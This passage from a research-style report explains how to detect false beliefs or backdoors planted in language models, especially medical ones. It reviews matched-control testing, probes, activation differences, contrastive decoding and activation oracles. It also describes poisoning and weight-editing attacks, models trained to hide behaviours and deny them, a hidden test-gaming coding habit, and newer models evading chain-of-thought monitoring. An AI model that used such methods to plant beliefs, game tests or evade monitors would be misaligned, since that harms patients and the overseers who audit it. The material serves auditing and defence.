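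With 300 independent cases, the uncertainty range around those 7 points is roughly 2.5 to 11.5. That range reflects only the choice of patients, and another training run might give a different result. Tian and Rizoiu call their own adjusted figure descriptive. In their study, A and P shared a random seed and B had a different one, so the two clean models, A and B, may have differed more by chance than A and P did. If so, the formula subtracts too much. When Tian and Rizoiu used B instead of A as the starting point for their smallest model, the average excess rose from 8.9 to 11.2 points at the higher dose of false text and fell from 6.4 to 5.3 at the lower one. An excess of a point or two in a single comparison is therefore weak evidence.

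### Errors nobody predicted

The formula counts only changes from the right advice to the suspected wrong advice. A model that has learned the false claim about kidneys might also recommend the wrong test, send the patient to hospital or decline to answer. The developer can calculate a separate excess for these errors by changing what *T* counts. Refusals and unreadable answers should stay in the total, since they don't give the patient the right advice.

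Planting a false capital can increase other errors more than the predicted one, which is choosing that capital. In the smallest model at the higher dose, the excess was 8.9 points for the planted capital and 11.0 points for other wrong cities. In a single run with a larger model, whose training text contained no true statements about the affected capitals, the excesses were 1.5 and 10.0 points. An auditor who counted only choices of the planted capital would have missed most of the excess errors.

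Which wrong answers a model chooses can also help explain its errors. When two clean Qwen models chose wrongly, they picked the capital that the false text would have planted 14–19% of the time, close to the one in seven expected by chance. The poisoned versions picked it in 33–37% of their wrong choices, so the false text had pushed errors towards its own claim. In a separate run with Gemma, the planted capital made up about a quarter of the wrong choices after both false training (26 of 95) and true training (8 of 32). The false training had made Gemma worse at the task generally, with little sign of a push towards the planted answer.

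### How many cases are enough

Suppose the developer tests 300 independent cases and none changes from right to wrong. If the true rate of such changes were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be

(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

As a rule of thumb, a test of *n* cases that finds no changed advice rules out only rates of change above about 3/*n*. If none of 300 cases changes, the true rate could still be about 1%, which would mean wrong advice in 10,000 of a million similar conversations. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases.

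The cases must be independent for this to hold. A developer might reach 300 by writing 25 versions of each of 12 patients, but a model that handles one version of a patient correctly will probably handle the others correctly too. If *m* is the number of versions per patient and *ρ* is the correlation between a model's results on two versions of the same patient, the test is worth only about

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

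independent cases. With *ρ* = 0.2, the 300 cases are worth about 52, and a clean result is compatible with a rate of nearly 6%. Tian and Rizoiu face the same problem with their game, in which each country appears on 25 boards, and they treat the boards as repeated measurements.

Clean models also disagree with each other, which further raises the number of test cases needed. If they differ on about 8% of cases in each direction, the developer needs more than 4,000 independent cases to distinguish an excess of one percentage point from zero. When the excess is small, choosing more informative cases may work better than adding ordinary ones.

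### What each question misses

The three questions work best together because each can miss a shift that another detects. The table lists some patterns, measured against the matched control, and their likely explanations.

| Direct question | Related question | Advice | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Unchanged | Unchanged | The model repeats the claim but doesn't use it |
| Changed | Changed | Unchanged | The estimate moved without crossing the decision threshold |
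| Unchanged | Changed | Changed | The belief weakened, but not enough to change a yes-or-no answer |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Changed | Training changed a disposition, or a belief nobody asked about |

Asking a model directly about a fact is a poor way to predict whether that fact will affect its decisions. When Tian and Rizoiu's smallest model was trained on fewer false sentences, it still passed the direct question for some capitals. The excess change in the game was 6.1 points for the facts it passed and 6.6 for those it failed, though the uncertainty allows a difference of several points either way. A finer measure of the direct answer was also a poor predictor, as its correlation with the change in decisions ranged from −0.63 to +0.77 across models, doses and runs.

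Asking the model a related question can fail to detect a false belief if the model has learned the answer separately, as with the euro and France. It also doesn't show how the model weighs a missed case against a needless test. The answer to the advice question depends on that weighing, but a change in the answer doesn't show what caused it.

The developer can test whether a false belief or a changed disposition caused the change in advice by adding the true fact to the prompt and, as a comparison, an irrelevant fact of the same length. In the bushfire study, a model trained on false posts stopped claiming arson arrests in all 12 answers once the prompt explained the correct legal categories, although three answers still gave a wrong number of charges. The matched control's prompt needs the same true fact, because true information can also improve a clean model's advice.

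### Cases near the threshold

A small belief shift is easiest to see in patients for whom the decision is close. In Smolin and Wilder's curve, a small shift *δ* in the logit of the model's estimate changes the chance of a recommendation by about

*b* × *p*(1 − *p*) × *δ*,

where *p* is the chance before the shift. This is largest when *p* is one half, which is exactly at the threshold. In the earlier example with *b* = 2 and a threshold of one third, a fall in the estimate from 0.36 to 0.30 lowered the chance of a recommendation from 56% to 42%. For a patient whose estimate starts at 0.70, a shift of the same size on the logit scale lowers it only from 96% to 93%.

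These cases are also the hardest to score, because experts are most likely to disagree when a decision is close. A developer can avoid this problem by changing one detail of a case, such as the patient's age, in small steps and recording where the advice changes. If the control starts recommending a test at age 62 and the changed model starts only at 74, the update has affected the advice, even if nobody can say which age is right.

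Advice also differs most between clean models near the threshold, so A and B must be compared on the same cases. Advice will change more often for patients near the threshold than for ordinary users, so a developer who wants both a sensitive test and an estimate of harm needs a separate, representative set of cases. That set should include clear-cut cases, where wrong advice may be rarer but is often more dangerous.

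It also helps to test cases that the false belief shouldn't affect. In the bushfire study, Tian and Rizoiu compared thresholds of 10, 50, 100 and 200 with each model's count of people charged. The true count, 24, and the common false answers, 133 and 183, all lie between 10 and 200, so confusing them can't change a decision at either of those two thresholds. If a decision there does change, something else has gone wrong.

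### Asking for surprising beliefs

The procedure requires the developer to know which claim to suspect. When nobody does, one easy approach is to ask the model. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently learned something false and asked them to identify it. A single question seldom worked well, but a four-turn conversation with a second model that didn't know the claim often revealed it. One model, trained on a false claim about the ALS drug Relyvrio, replied that it was hard to be specific without details, but then gave that drug as an example of a subject open to different interpretations.

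When the researchers simply asked models whether they had any surprising or unconventional beliefs, the models often named the planted claim. The researchers traced this to the training documents, which contained words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text does. Training had probably taught the models to associate the claim with such words.

Real errors may lack that clue, because text containing an outdated guideline or a common misconception usually treats it as ordinary. Sensational misinformation might still show the clue to some degree. The planted claims were also prominent because the researchers trained each model on thousands of documents about a single subject. When they asked a model what *true* information it had recently learned, it named the planted claim about as often as when they asked about false information. The models seem to have named what stood out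 from their training rather than what they judged likely to be false.

A claim scattered thinly through pre-training would stand out much less. Even in these experiments, adding ordinary web pages and a special tag to the training documents left the models almost unable to identify the claim when asked what they had learned. Asking a model for surprising beliefs takes little effort and is still worthwhile if the auditor treats each reply as a lead to test, but a model that names nothing may still hold a false belief.

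### Reading the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and auditors can search that text for the false claim. If the changed model writes that the man has neither diabetes nor high blood pressure and so almost certainly has healthy kidneys, while the control model doesn't, the auditor has a good idea of what to test next.

A model is unlikely to correct a false belief while reasoning about what to advise. Slocum and colleagues' models rarely switched between the false claim and the truth partway through their reasoning. When they did, they tended to switch to the truth on the least plausible claims and to the falsehood on the more plausible ones.

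A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because a model may rely on a belief without writing it down. This may be becoming more common. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's monitorability was lower than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing, here from its written reasoning (chain of thought). The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as calling the decrease "substantial".

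Astra's ability to control what it writes is one reason for concern. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, when testers told models to change their reasoning in some way, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. These figures are for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no written reasoning.

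OpenAI cautions that its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade its monitors. This makes them an imperfect guide to false beliefs, because a model that treats a false claim about kidneys as true has no obvious reason to hide it.

A model's ability to reach an answer without writing out the steps probably matters more for advice, since a false premise might then never appear in the text. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports on OpenAI research that measured this ability separately from control over the reasoning. Models that predict text better before post-training also reason better without writing, and some changes in architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and training on text from other models can both increase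 a model's control over what it writes. Both measures are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but the researchers expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as finding that Astra's successor evades such monitoring better in some tests.

So an auditor should not test fewer cases just because the model's reasoning is clean. The excess-change formula doesn't use the reasoning, so it works equally well if a provider hides that text or shows only a summary.

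### Without the earlier version

An outside auditor who has only the current model can't calculate *T*(A, P), because they have nothing to compare it with. The auditor can count how often the model's advice is wrong but can't tell whether an update caused the errors or the model has always made them. In the bushfire study, even the models that had read only neutral text got most decisions wrong.

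Another company's model is a poor comparison because the two models differ in far more than one belief. Access to the earlier version helps only partly, since a new release usually changes many things at once. Isolating the effect of false text requires a matched control. An auditor would need the training text and the means to repeat the training to build one, and few people outside the developer have these.

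The auditor can still compare the model's direct answers with its advice, or add a true fact to the prompt and see whether the advice improves. If it does, the advice probably depends on something the model currently gets wrong, though the test can't show when or how the error arose.

Auditors can also build their own record by giving each new version the same cases and saving the full answers, with the dates and settings. Repeated audits of mental-health recommendations work this way. Keeping some cases private reduces the risk that they end up in a later model's training data. But the record covers only the questions the auditors thought to ask. If someone discovers an error about kidney disease after the provider has withdrawn the old version, an outsider can no longer find out what that version would have said about the 70-year-old man.

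## Detecting changed beliefs by inspecting and comparing models

A developer who still has both versions of a medical model can compare the models themselves as well as their advice. The developer can compare their internal activity, which requires the weights, or the probabilities they give to each possible next token. Either comparison might point to a changed belief about kidney disease even if nobody wrote a test case about kidneys.

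### Linear probes

To train a linear probe for truth, an auditor needs access to the model's internal activity and a few hundred statements already known to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Marseille is the capital of France". The auditor runs each statement through the model and records *h*, the list of numbers that one layer computes at the end of the statement. The probe turns these numbers into a score:

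score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*w*·*h* + *b*))).

Here *w* gives each number in *h* a weight, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until true statements score close to 1 and false ones close to 0, leaving the language model unchanged. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that models represent truth in a form simple enough for such a classifier to detect.

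High accuracy on the training statements is little evidence that the probe detects truth. One layer of Qwen 2.5 7B produces 3,584 numbers, so with only 400 statements, some choice of *w* will almost always separate them perfectly, even with random labels. The auditor has to test the probe on new statements, preferably about other subjects, because a probe trained only on capitals may detect something specific to capitals rather than truth.

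Suppose a probe trained on the old version of a model gives the statement "kidney disease often occurs without diabetes or high blood pressure" a score of 0.9 in that version and 0.4 in the new one. The update may have changed the belief, or it may have changed the model's activity so much that the probe is no longer accurate. In the second case, unrelated true statements would probably score lower too, and a probe trained on the new version should restore the scores. If the kidney disease statement's score also fell in a matched control without the false text, that text probably wasn't the cause.

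The scale of a score comes from the labels used in training, so even a score of 0.4 that passes these checks doesn't mean that the model assigns the claim a 40% probability. The score also doesn't show whether the model uses the claim, which Slocum and colleagues tested with practical tasks.

A probe can also learn to recognise a particular model. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned models to hide one of five secret words and trained probes to tell which word a model was hiding. The probes were almost always right, even when the model was answering an unrelated request. But the training and test examples came from the same fine-tuned models, so the researchers caution that the probes may have recognised the model instead of the word. A probe trained to separate an old version of a model from a new one could likewise recognise the version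 without detecting any belief.

### Activation differences

A probe needs a claim to test. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for changes without one, using the weights of both versions. They ran the two versions on 10,000 random web texts and, for each of the first five tokens, subtracted the activity in the middle layer:

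δ = *h*(new) − *h*(old).

They then averaged δ over all the texts. Because the texts are unrelated, the average mostly reflects a change that appears in the new version whatever text it processes.

The researchers interpreted this average in two ways. They inserted it into a short prompt to see which words the model then predicted, and they added a scaled-up version to the model's activity while it answered ordinary requests. With a small Gemma model trained on false baking facts, the first method produced words such as "culinary". Under the second method, the model gave instructions for baking a cake when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

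The study covered 33 altered models, 20 of them trained on false facts through synthetic documents. An agent based on GPT-5 received the results and could send up to five prompts to both versions of each model. It identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. Without the activation differences, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Identifying the subject a model was trained on is much easier than identifying the claim it was taught. For the baking model, the agent passed if it recognised that the training was about baking. Higher grades required details, such as the false temperature of 450°F, and the agent scored at least 4 out of 5 for only 30% of the models. A correct update about kidney disease could leave much the same trace as a false one, so a developer who finds such a trace still has to find out what the model now believes.

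The traces were strong because the training was narrow. When every document is about baking, a model can predict them better by keeping its representation of baking active all the time. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing this constant activity in the new version with the old version's activity. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the training documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text.

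Mixing ordinary web text into the training data weakened the traces. When web text made up half the data, the agent's average grade no longer rose above the pass mark of 2. Slocum and colleagues used the same mixture to implant their claims. The mixing also weakened the false belief, most clearly in a small Llama model but much less in the Qwen and Gemma models. A model can therefore keep a planted belief that this method no longer detects.

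Broad chat training left little or no trace. A real medical update covers many subjects, so it probably resembles the mixed training more than the narrow training. But the auditor doesn't need the exact previous version. For five false facts in two models, the agent did about as well when the researchers subtracted a version from before the model's chat training.

### Contrastive decoding

With less access, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, recovered more detail. Their method, contrastive decoding, needs only the probabilities that the two versions give to each possible next token. It generates new text from adjusted probabilities, using the formula

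log *p*(adjusted) = (1 + β) log *p*(new) − β log *p*(old) + constant.

With β = 1, the setting they used, the adjusted probability is proportional to *p*(new)² / *p*(old). Suppose a text begins "Bake the cake at", and treat each temperature as one token. The old version gives 350, the true temperature, a probability of 0.60 and 450, a false one, a probability of 0.02. The new version gives them 0.40 and 0.30. The adjusted weights are 0.40²/0.60 ≈ 0.27 for 350 and 0.30²/0.02 = 4.5 for 450. The new version is still more likely to produce 350 than 450, but with the adjusted weights, 450 appears about 17 times as often as 350.

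The formula alone would also give high weights to nonsensical tokens. A token with a probability of 0.001 in the new version and 0.0000001 in the old one would have a weight of 10, higher than the weight of either temperature. The method therefore excludes any token less than a tenth as probable as the new version's most probable token.

Brzozowski and colleagues left out the usual chat format and started each text with nothing or with a single word such as "The" or "It", to avoid suggesting a subject. They generated 50 texts per model, had another model summarise them, and graded the summary against the planted facts. A grade of 4 required at least two exact details. Their method averaged 4 or more in 16 of the 20 combinations of five false claims and four models. A method using activation differences averaged 2.4 on the same scale. They report that their own method did better in 19 of the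 20 combinations, but their table shows a tie in one of those 19.

The subtraction mattered most in the largest model. When the researchers sampled from the changed version alone, samples from a Gemma model with 1 billion weights still revealed enough for an average grade of 3.71, while those from a Qwen model with 32 billion averaged 1.82. Three of the four weaker results with subtraction also came from that Qwen model. Different settings raised its average to 4.36, but the researchers could tell that these settings worked because they already knew the planted facts.

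The method recovers what the training text contained, which may differ from what the model believes. Many of the recovered texts mentioned a Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who appeared as a baking researcher, a drug regulator and an expert on Roman concrete. The model that wrote the training documents had invented and kept reusing her. Contrastive decoding might also bring out a claim that a document mentioned only to reject it. The auditor would still need to ask the model about kidneys to learn which version of the claim it had adopted.

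### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's internal activity. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one from a copy of the model they wanted to study. They recorded the original's activity on a prompt and added it to the copy's activity at placeholder positions in a question such as "Is this statement true?" If *v* is the recorded activity and *h* the oracle's own, the new activity is

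*h*′ = *h* + |*h*| × *v*/|*v*|.

This keeps the direction of the recorded activity but scales it to match the size of the oracle's own activity. The oracle learned from about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classifications and predictions of nearby text. The auditor needs the weights of the model under study, but can use an oracle trained on the original model to examine a fine-tuned version of it.

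Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on models that gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internal activity. It also did better than such methods on models trained to treat the user as a man or a woman while denying that they had this information, which is closer to a hidden belief than a secret word is. For models trained on bad medical or risky financial advice, the oracle received the activation differences and identified the subject of the training about as well as earlier methods did. Half of the training data was ordinary conversations, so the traces were weaker than in the narrowest experiments.

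An oracle tends to answer even when it has little evidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on the secret-word task and found them right on 17% to 65% of samples. Asking an oracle for a confidence score didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In two examples where the hidden word was "blue", one oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the answers agreed worked much better.

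The best method was to give the oracle a list of possible words and calculate the probability it assigned to each. This raised accuracy for every oracle and more than doubled it for one. A developer who suspects a false belief about kidneys could use a list that includes "common" and "rare". A developer with no specific suspicion has to rely on free answers, which are less accurate. Accuracy also depends on which layer the activity comes from. One oracle was right 6% of the time with activity from the middle of the model and 41% with activity from three quarters of the way through. The researchers found the better layer by testing words they already knew, so an auditor would first need a similar set of known cases.

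Training an oracle on the suspect model can make it worse at finding what that model hides. Bersia and Gaintseva compared oracles on models trained only to give hints about a hidden word. An oracle trained on the original model's activity recovered the exact word 94% of the time. The rate fell to 71% for an oracle trained on a model hiding a different word, and to 35% for one trained on a model hiding the same word. The researchers could still detect the word in that last oracle's own activity, so the oracle had received the information but often left it out of its answer. This is possibly because the word's trace was present throughout training but never helped answer the training questions. A developer should therefore train the oracle on the pre-update version of the model.

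### Without a clean earlier version

Outside auditors often have an open model's weights but no reference model to compare them with. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) create a substitute by training a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The two models should then match on ordinary prompts but differ on prompts that trigger behaviour this training didn't cover.

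The researchers measured the mismatch on 518 groups of ten prompts and scored each group by how many standard deviations its average lay above the average for harmless prompts. One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1, and prompts that showed an obsession with other fictional worlds scored 2.7, though neither kind triggered the behaviour. An auditor who didn't know about the planted behaviour could have found it by investigating these related prompts.

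In eight models with backdoors, prompts that contained the trigger scored between 7 and 205. Scores were lower for politically sensitive questions about China in two released Chinese models that the researchers had not altered. Qwen2.5 scored 5.0, and DeepSeek scored 0.9, which is below the cut-off of 1.645 for the top 5%. All the models had 7 to 9 billion weights, and the researchers don't know whether the method works on much larger ones.

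The method suits behaviour that appears only under rare conditions. If the ordinary prompts include questions that trigger the behaviour, the substitute learns it too and the mismatch disappears. A false belief about kidneys could affect many everyday health questions, so the substitute might acquire the belief the auditor wants to find. Even when the method works, it only ranks prompts, so it might point to questions about kidneys without showing what the model believes about them.

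In *ToxScreen* (2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues gave the auditor only the weights and a description of the unwanted behaviour. They released about 800 models with backdoors and tested ways to find the triggers. The simplest method inserted about 24,000 tokens, one at a time, into roughly 150 prompts and counted how often each token produced the behaviour. This found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. However, the researchers had included the trigger in the list of tokens. An auditor would have to guess it, and the same list allows 576 million two-token combinations.

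A more elaborate search, which adjusts a string step by step to make the unwanted behaviour more likely, never found the planted trigger, but it did find strings that got around the model's safety training in general. Hughes and colleagues suggest that being unusually easy to break this way is a warning sign. Some poisoned models also had unusual scores on tests of truthfulness.

Searching for a trigger could help if a model gave false kidney advice only when a prompt named a certain clinic. But most of the beliefs planted in the experiments on training had no trigger.

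### Several tools, the same models

These results are hard to compare because the studies used different test models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an auditing agent with 13 different sets of tools on the same 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests. The researchers taught these behaviours through example conversations or synthetic documents, then trained the models not to confess them. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, succeeded if any of its ten final guesses about a model's hidden behaviour was right.

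With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. With this tool, a helper model wrote many different openings, and the target continued them as plain text, outside the chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

On models trained with synthetic documents and the weaker training against confession, tools that used internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Activation oracles were among the best of these tools. The agent discovered one such model's hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs with an oracle, and in one of 16 without extra tools. But on models with the stronger training against confession, tools that used internal activity did slightly worse on average than chat alone.

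Useful evidence didn't always lead the agent to the right conclusion. One model hid a habit of writing code that merely reproduced the expected test results. A tool detected activity related to programming contests, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the habit. Steering models towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models then confessed to faults they didn't have.

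AuditBench can't show which method would be best at finding a changed belief about kidneys, because most of its hidden behaviours are dispositions rather than false facts, and it doesn't test activation differences, contrastive decoding or activation-matched fine-tuning. It does show that the way researchers alter a model strongly affects how easy the model is to audit. Average success was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which were trained on synthetic documents and trained less strongly against confessing, and 22.2% for the hardest.

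### Internal signals and clinical answers

Basu and colleagues compared what a probe could read from a model with the model's answers to users. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient messages and notes. Doctors had judged that 144 of these contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model's answers identified 65 of the hazards, or 45.1%. A linear probe trained on the doctors' labels separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. The researchers subtracted the first percentage from the second and reported a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its behaviour.

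That subtraction is misleading because the two figures measure different things. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hazard gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, so guessing gives 50%. The share of hazards caught depends heavily on how high a score must be to raise an alarm, but AUROC doesn't. A model that raised an alarm about every patient would catch 100% of hazards, and the same subtraction would give it a gap of −1.8 points, even though it couldn't tell hazards from harmless cases.

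Accuracy is a fairer basis for comparison. The probe classified 96.3% of cases correctly, and the model's answers were correct in 70.3%. Even if all 15 of the probe's errors were missed hazards, it would have caught about 90% of the hazards. The share caught by the model was also underestimated, because the program that scored its answers searched for fixed phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed other wordings. A better program put that share at 72.9%. On these figures, the gap in hazards caught is still large, at least 17 points.

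Some of the remaining gap may come from the choice of cases. A doctor wrote 200 of them, of which 132 contained hazards. The other 200 were real messages, of which 12 contained hazards. A classifier that recognised only which source a case came from would have an AUROC of about 83% and catch 92% of the hazards, though with many false alarms. The probe did better overall, but its AUROC was already 96% at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, so the wording alone may separate many of the cases.

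The researchers then tried to get the models to catch the hazards they had missed by changing the models' activity. One attempt used Steerling-8B, which routes its calculations through thousands of named medical concepts, and the others used Qwen. The table includes the strongest versions of the last two methods.

| Change to the model's activity | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
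|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts in Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| 20 features linked to hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shift towards activity from detected hazards, layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Shift towards activity from detected hazards, layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing the relevant concepts worked no better than changing random ones. Even the best method left 60 of 79 hazards uncorrected, and at a standard strength it lost as many detections as it gained. The result may also overstate how well the method works, since the researchers calculated the shift from the same cases they tested it on. They report its effect only on hazards, so some of the gain could come from the model raising more alarms about everyone. They suggest using the probe as a separate alarm that sends cases to a person.

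A developer who finds correct information or a false belief inside a model therefore can't assume that the model's advice reflects it. Finding no changed belief is also only weak evidence that nothing changed, because researchers tested most of these methods on models they had deliberately altered, often with thousands of texts on one subject, and an ordinary update may leave much fainter traces. When inspection does reveal a changed belief, the developer can use it to choose which patients to include in a test against a matched control, but only the advice the models give in that test can show whether the belief has carried over.

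## Medical advice

A model that has learned something false about medicine may repeat it when asked, get an exam question wrong, or give a patient worse advice. Only the last is evidence that the false belief carries over into advice, but most studies of medical models measure factual answers or exam results. An exam question about what to do next for a patient is close to a request for advice, except that it lists the possible answers.

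### False articles in the training text

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, summarises a study by Alber and colleagues. They had a language model write false medical articles, substituted them for part of The Pile, an open collection of training text, and trained models on the result. Reviewers who didn't know which model had written a text judged whether it could harm a patient. According to NYU Langone, the health system where the researchers did the work, replacing 0.001% of the training data was enough to significantly raise the risk of harm.

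The size of the effect is less clear. TechSpot reports that at this dose over 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information, while *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports a 4.8% increase in harmful completions. "Incorrect" and "harmful" may not mean the same thing. If they roughly do, and the 4.8% is in percentage points, a model trained without the false articles would have erred 2% to 3% of the time. If the 4.8% is a relative increase, that model would have erred almost 7% of the time, and the false articles would have added only about a third of a percentage point.

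The dose of misinformation, 0.001% of training tokens, is also larger than it sounds. TechSpot quotes the researchers as estimating that a similar attack on Llama 2 would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so that dose would be 20 million tokens, or 500 per article. According to NYU Langone, the team injected misinformation into GPT-4 and Llama 2, but the Llama 2 figure is an estimate, not a result from attacking that model. Slocum and colleagues used the same number of documents, of about the same length, to implant a single claim in a finished model. Graf and colleagues found that post-training on clean conversations removed most of a planted preference, so the effect of the same dose might be smaller once a model has been post-trained into an assistant.

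The poisoned models also produced more harmful text on medical subjects that the false articles didn't cover. A false belief about one treatment does not imply errors about an unrelated one, so some of the harm probably came from a more general change in the models. Common medical benchmarks did not detect any of this harm. The study measured free text about medical topics, which resembles advice more than exam answers do, but no patient's treatment depended on the text.

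The researchers propose checking a model's output against a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the established relations between them, such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Artsi and colleagues give its F1 score as 85.7%. F1 combines *R*, the share of harmful content that the check catches, with *P*, the share of its alarms that are right:

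F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Solving for *P* gives about 80%, so roughly one alarm in five was false. In ordinary use, the share of false alarms would be much higher, because harmful answers are rarer. If half the passages in the simulation were harmful, the check raised an alarm on about 23% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates, if only one answer in 100 were harmful, about 4% of the alarms would be right. The check also has nothing to flag if the model leaves out a test that a patient needs.

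### Edited medical facts

An older study, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024), edited a model's weights directly. It altered 1.1% of them, all in one layer, with a method much like ROME, and tested 1,025 false biomedical facts. After an edit, the model gave the true completion of a sentence a lower probability and the false one a much higher one, even when the researchers reworded the sentence.

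One example doubles the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol) from 4,000 to 8,000 milligrams, which could damage a patient's liver. A false belief like this hardly needs to carry over into advice, because stating the maximum dose already tells patients how much they can take. In another example, an edited model's answers about several aspects of nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, presented it as a treatment for high blood sugar.

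To measure this more widely, the researchers calculated how closely the models' free text resembled the false claims, and found significantly more resemblance after the edits. But text that rejects a claim also resembles it, so similarity is only a rough guide to what a model would tell a patient.

They also edited Llama 3 8B with false statements linked to questions from the US medical licensing exam, and the model's answers changed on 36.0% of the questions. This figure includes every changed answer, so some may have changed from one wrong answer to another. Editing a version of the model with true statements would have shown how much of the change came from the falsehoods and how much from the editing itself. The researchers call such attacks hard to detect because the edited models predicted ordinary text as well as before. But that is an average, and it could easily stay the same even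 if other medical answers got worse. Mao and colleagues found a good deal of damage to unrelated answers after edits with ROME.

Editing is a particular concern for hospitals because many want to keep patient data on their own computers, which requires an open model. They may download one that someone else has adapted for medicine and shared, and anyone who handled the model before the hospital did could have edited it.

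### Training on bad recommendations

In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) measured models' recommendations for real patients. They took hospital notes from the MIMIC-III database and had models write either normal advice or advice that discouraged vaccination, recommended dangerous drug combinations or called for unnecessary scans. They fine-tuned one version of each model on the normal advice and another on the bad advice. They also tested the original models with a prompt telling them to give bad advice.

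The table shows the percentage of patients for whom the models made each recommendation. Judging by the size of the steps between percentages, there were about 200 patients.

| Model and recommendation | Original | Trained on normal advice | Trained on bad advice | Prompted to give bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, vaccine | 88.1 | 99.5 | 20.4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o, dangerous drug combination | 1.0 | 0.5 | 60.2 | 61.2 |
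| GPT-4o, MRI scan | 29.9 | 45.5 | 97.0 | 93.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, vaccine | 99.5 | 100.0 | 12.9 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, dangerous drug combination | 3.0 | 5.5 | 94.5 | 86.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, vaccine | 8.0 | 86.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The model trained on normal advice serves as a matched control, and the last row shows why it is needed. The original Llama 2 70B rarely recommended vaccines, so compared with it, the bad advice seems to have had little effect. Compared with the control, the model trained on bad advice recommended vaccines to 84 fewer of every 100 patients. Comparing with the original can also overstate the effect. With GPT-4o and MRI scans, training on normal advice alone raised the rate by almost 16 points, which that comparison would have attributed to the bad advice.

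These are the largest changes in medical advice in any of the experiments, but they aren't clear evidence that changed beliefs carried over into advice. The models were trained on examples of bad recommendations, not on a false claim about vaccines or drugs. A model could learn to recommend a dangerous combination without any change in its belief that the combination is dangerous, much as models trained on bad medical advice became malicious in other subjects. The results from prompting are even weaker evidence about belief, because the models were following an order. *When Helpfulness Backfires* reports that models don't reliably resist requests for medical misinformation, even when they have the knowledge to recognise the requests as illogical.

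Asking the trained models directly whether the drugs are safe together would help to distinguish a changed belief from a changed disposition. Yang and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o three general medical exams and found scores "of the same level" after good and bad training. That is fair for the scan advice. But the model trained to discourage vaccination scored 69.9% on one exam, against 73.6% for its control, and the model trained on dangerous combinations scored 61.2% on another, against 67.7%. Both gaps are more than three times their standard error, but they are small compared with the change in advice, and a score of 69.9% would not reveal that the model had mostly stopped recommending vaccines.

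The attack needed a lot of bad advice in the fine-tuning data. As the share of bad advice grew, the models made more bad recommendations, though for CT scans and X-rays the effect levelled off at about 75%. An outsider who slips a few false records into a hospital's training data would therefore probably have a much smaller effect than those in the table. Newer models were no safer, and Llama 3.3 70B was easier to corrupt than the Llama 2 models.

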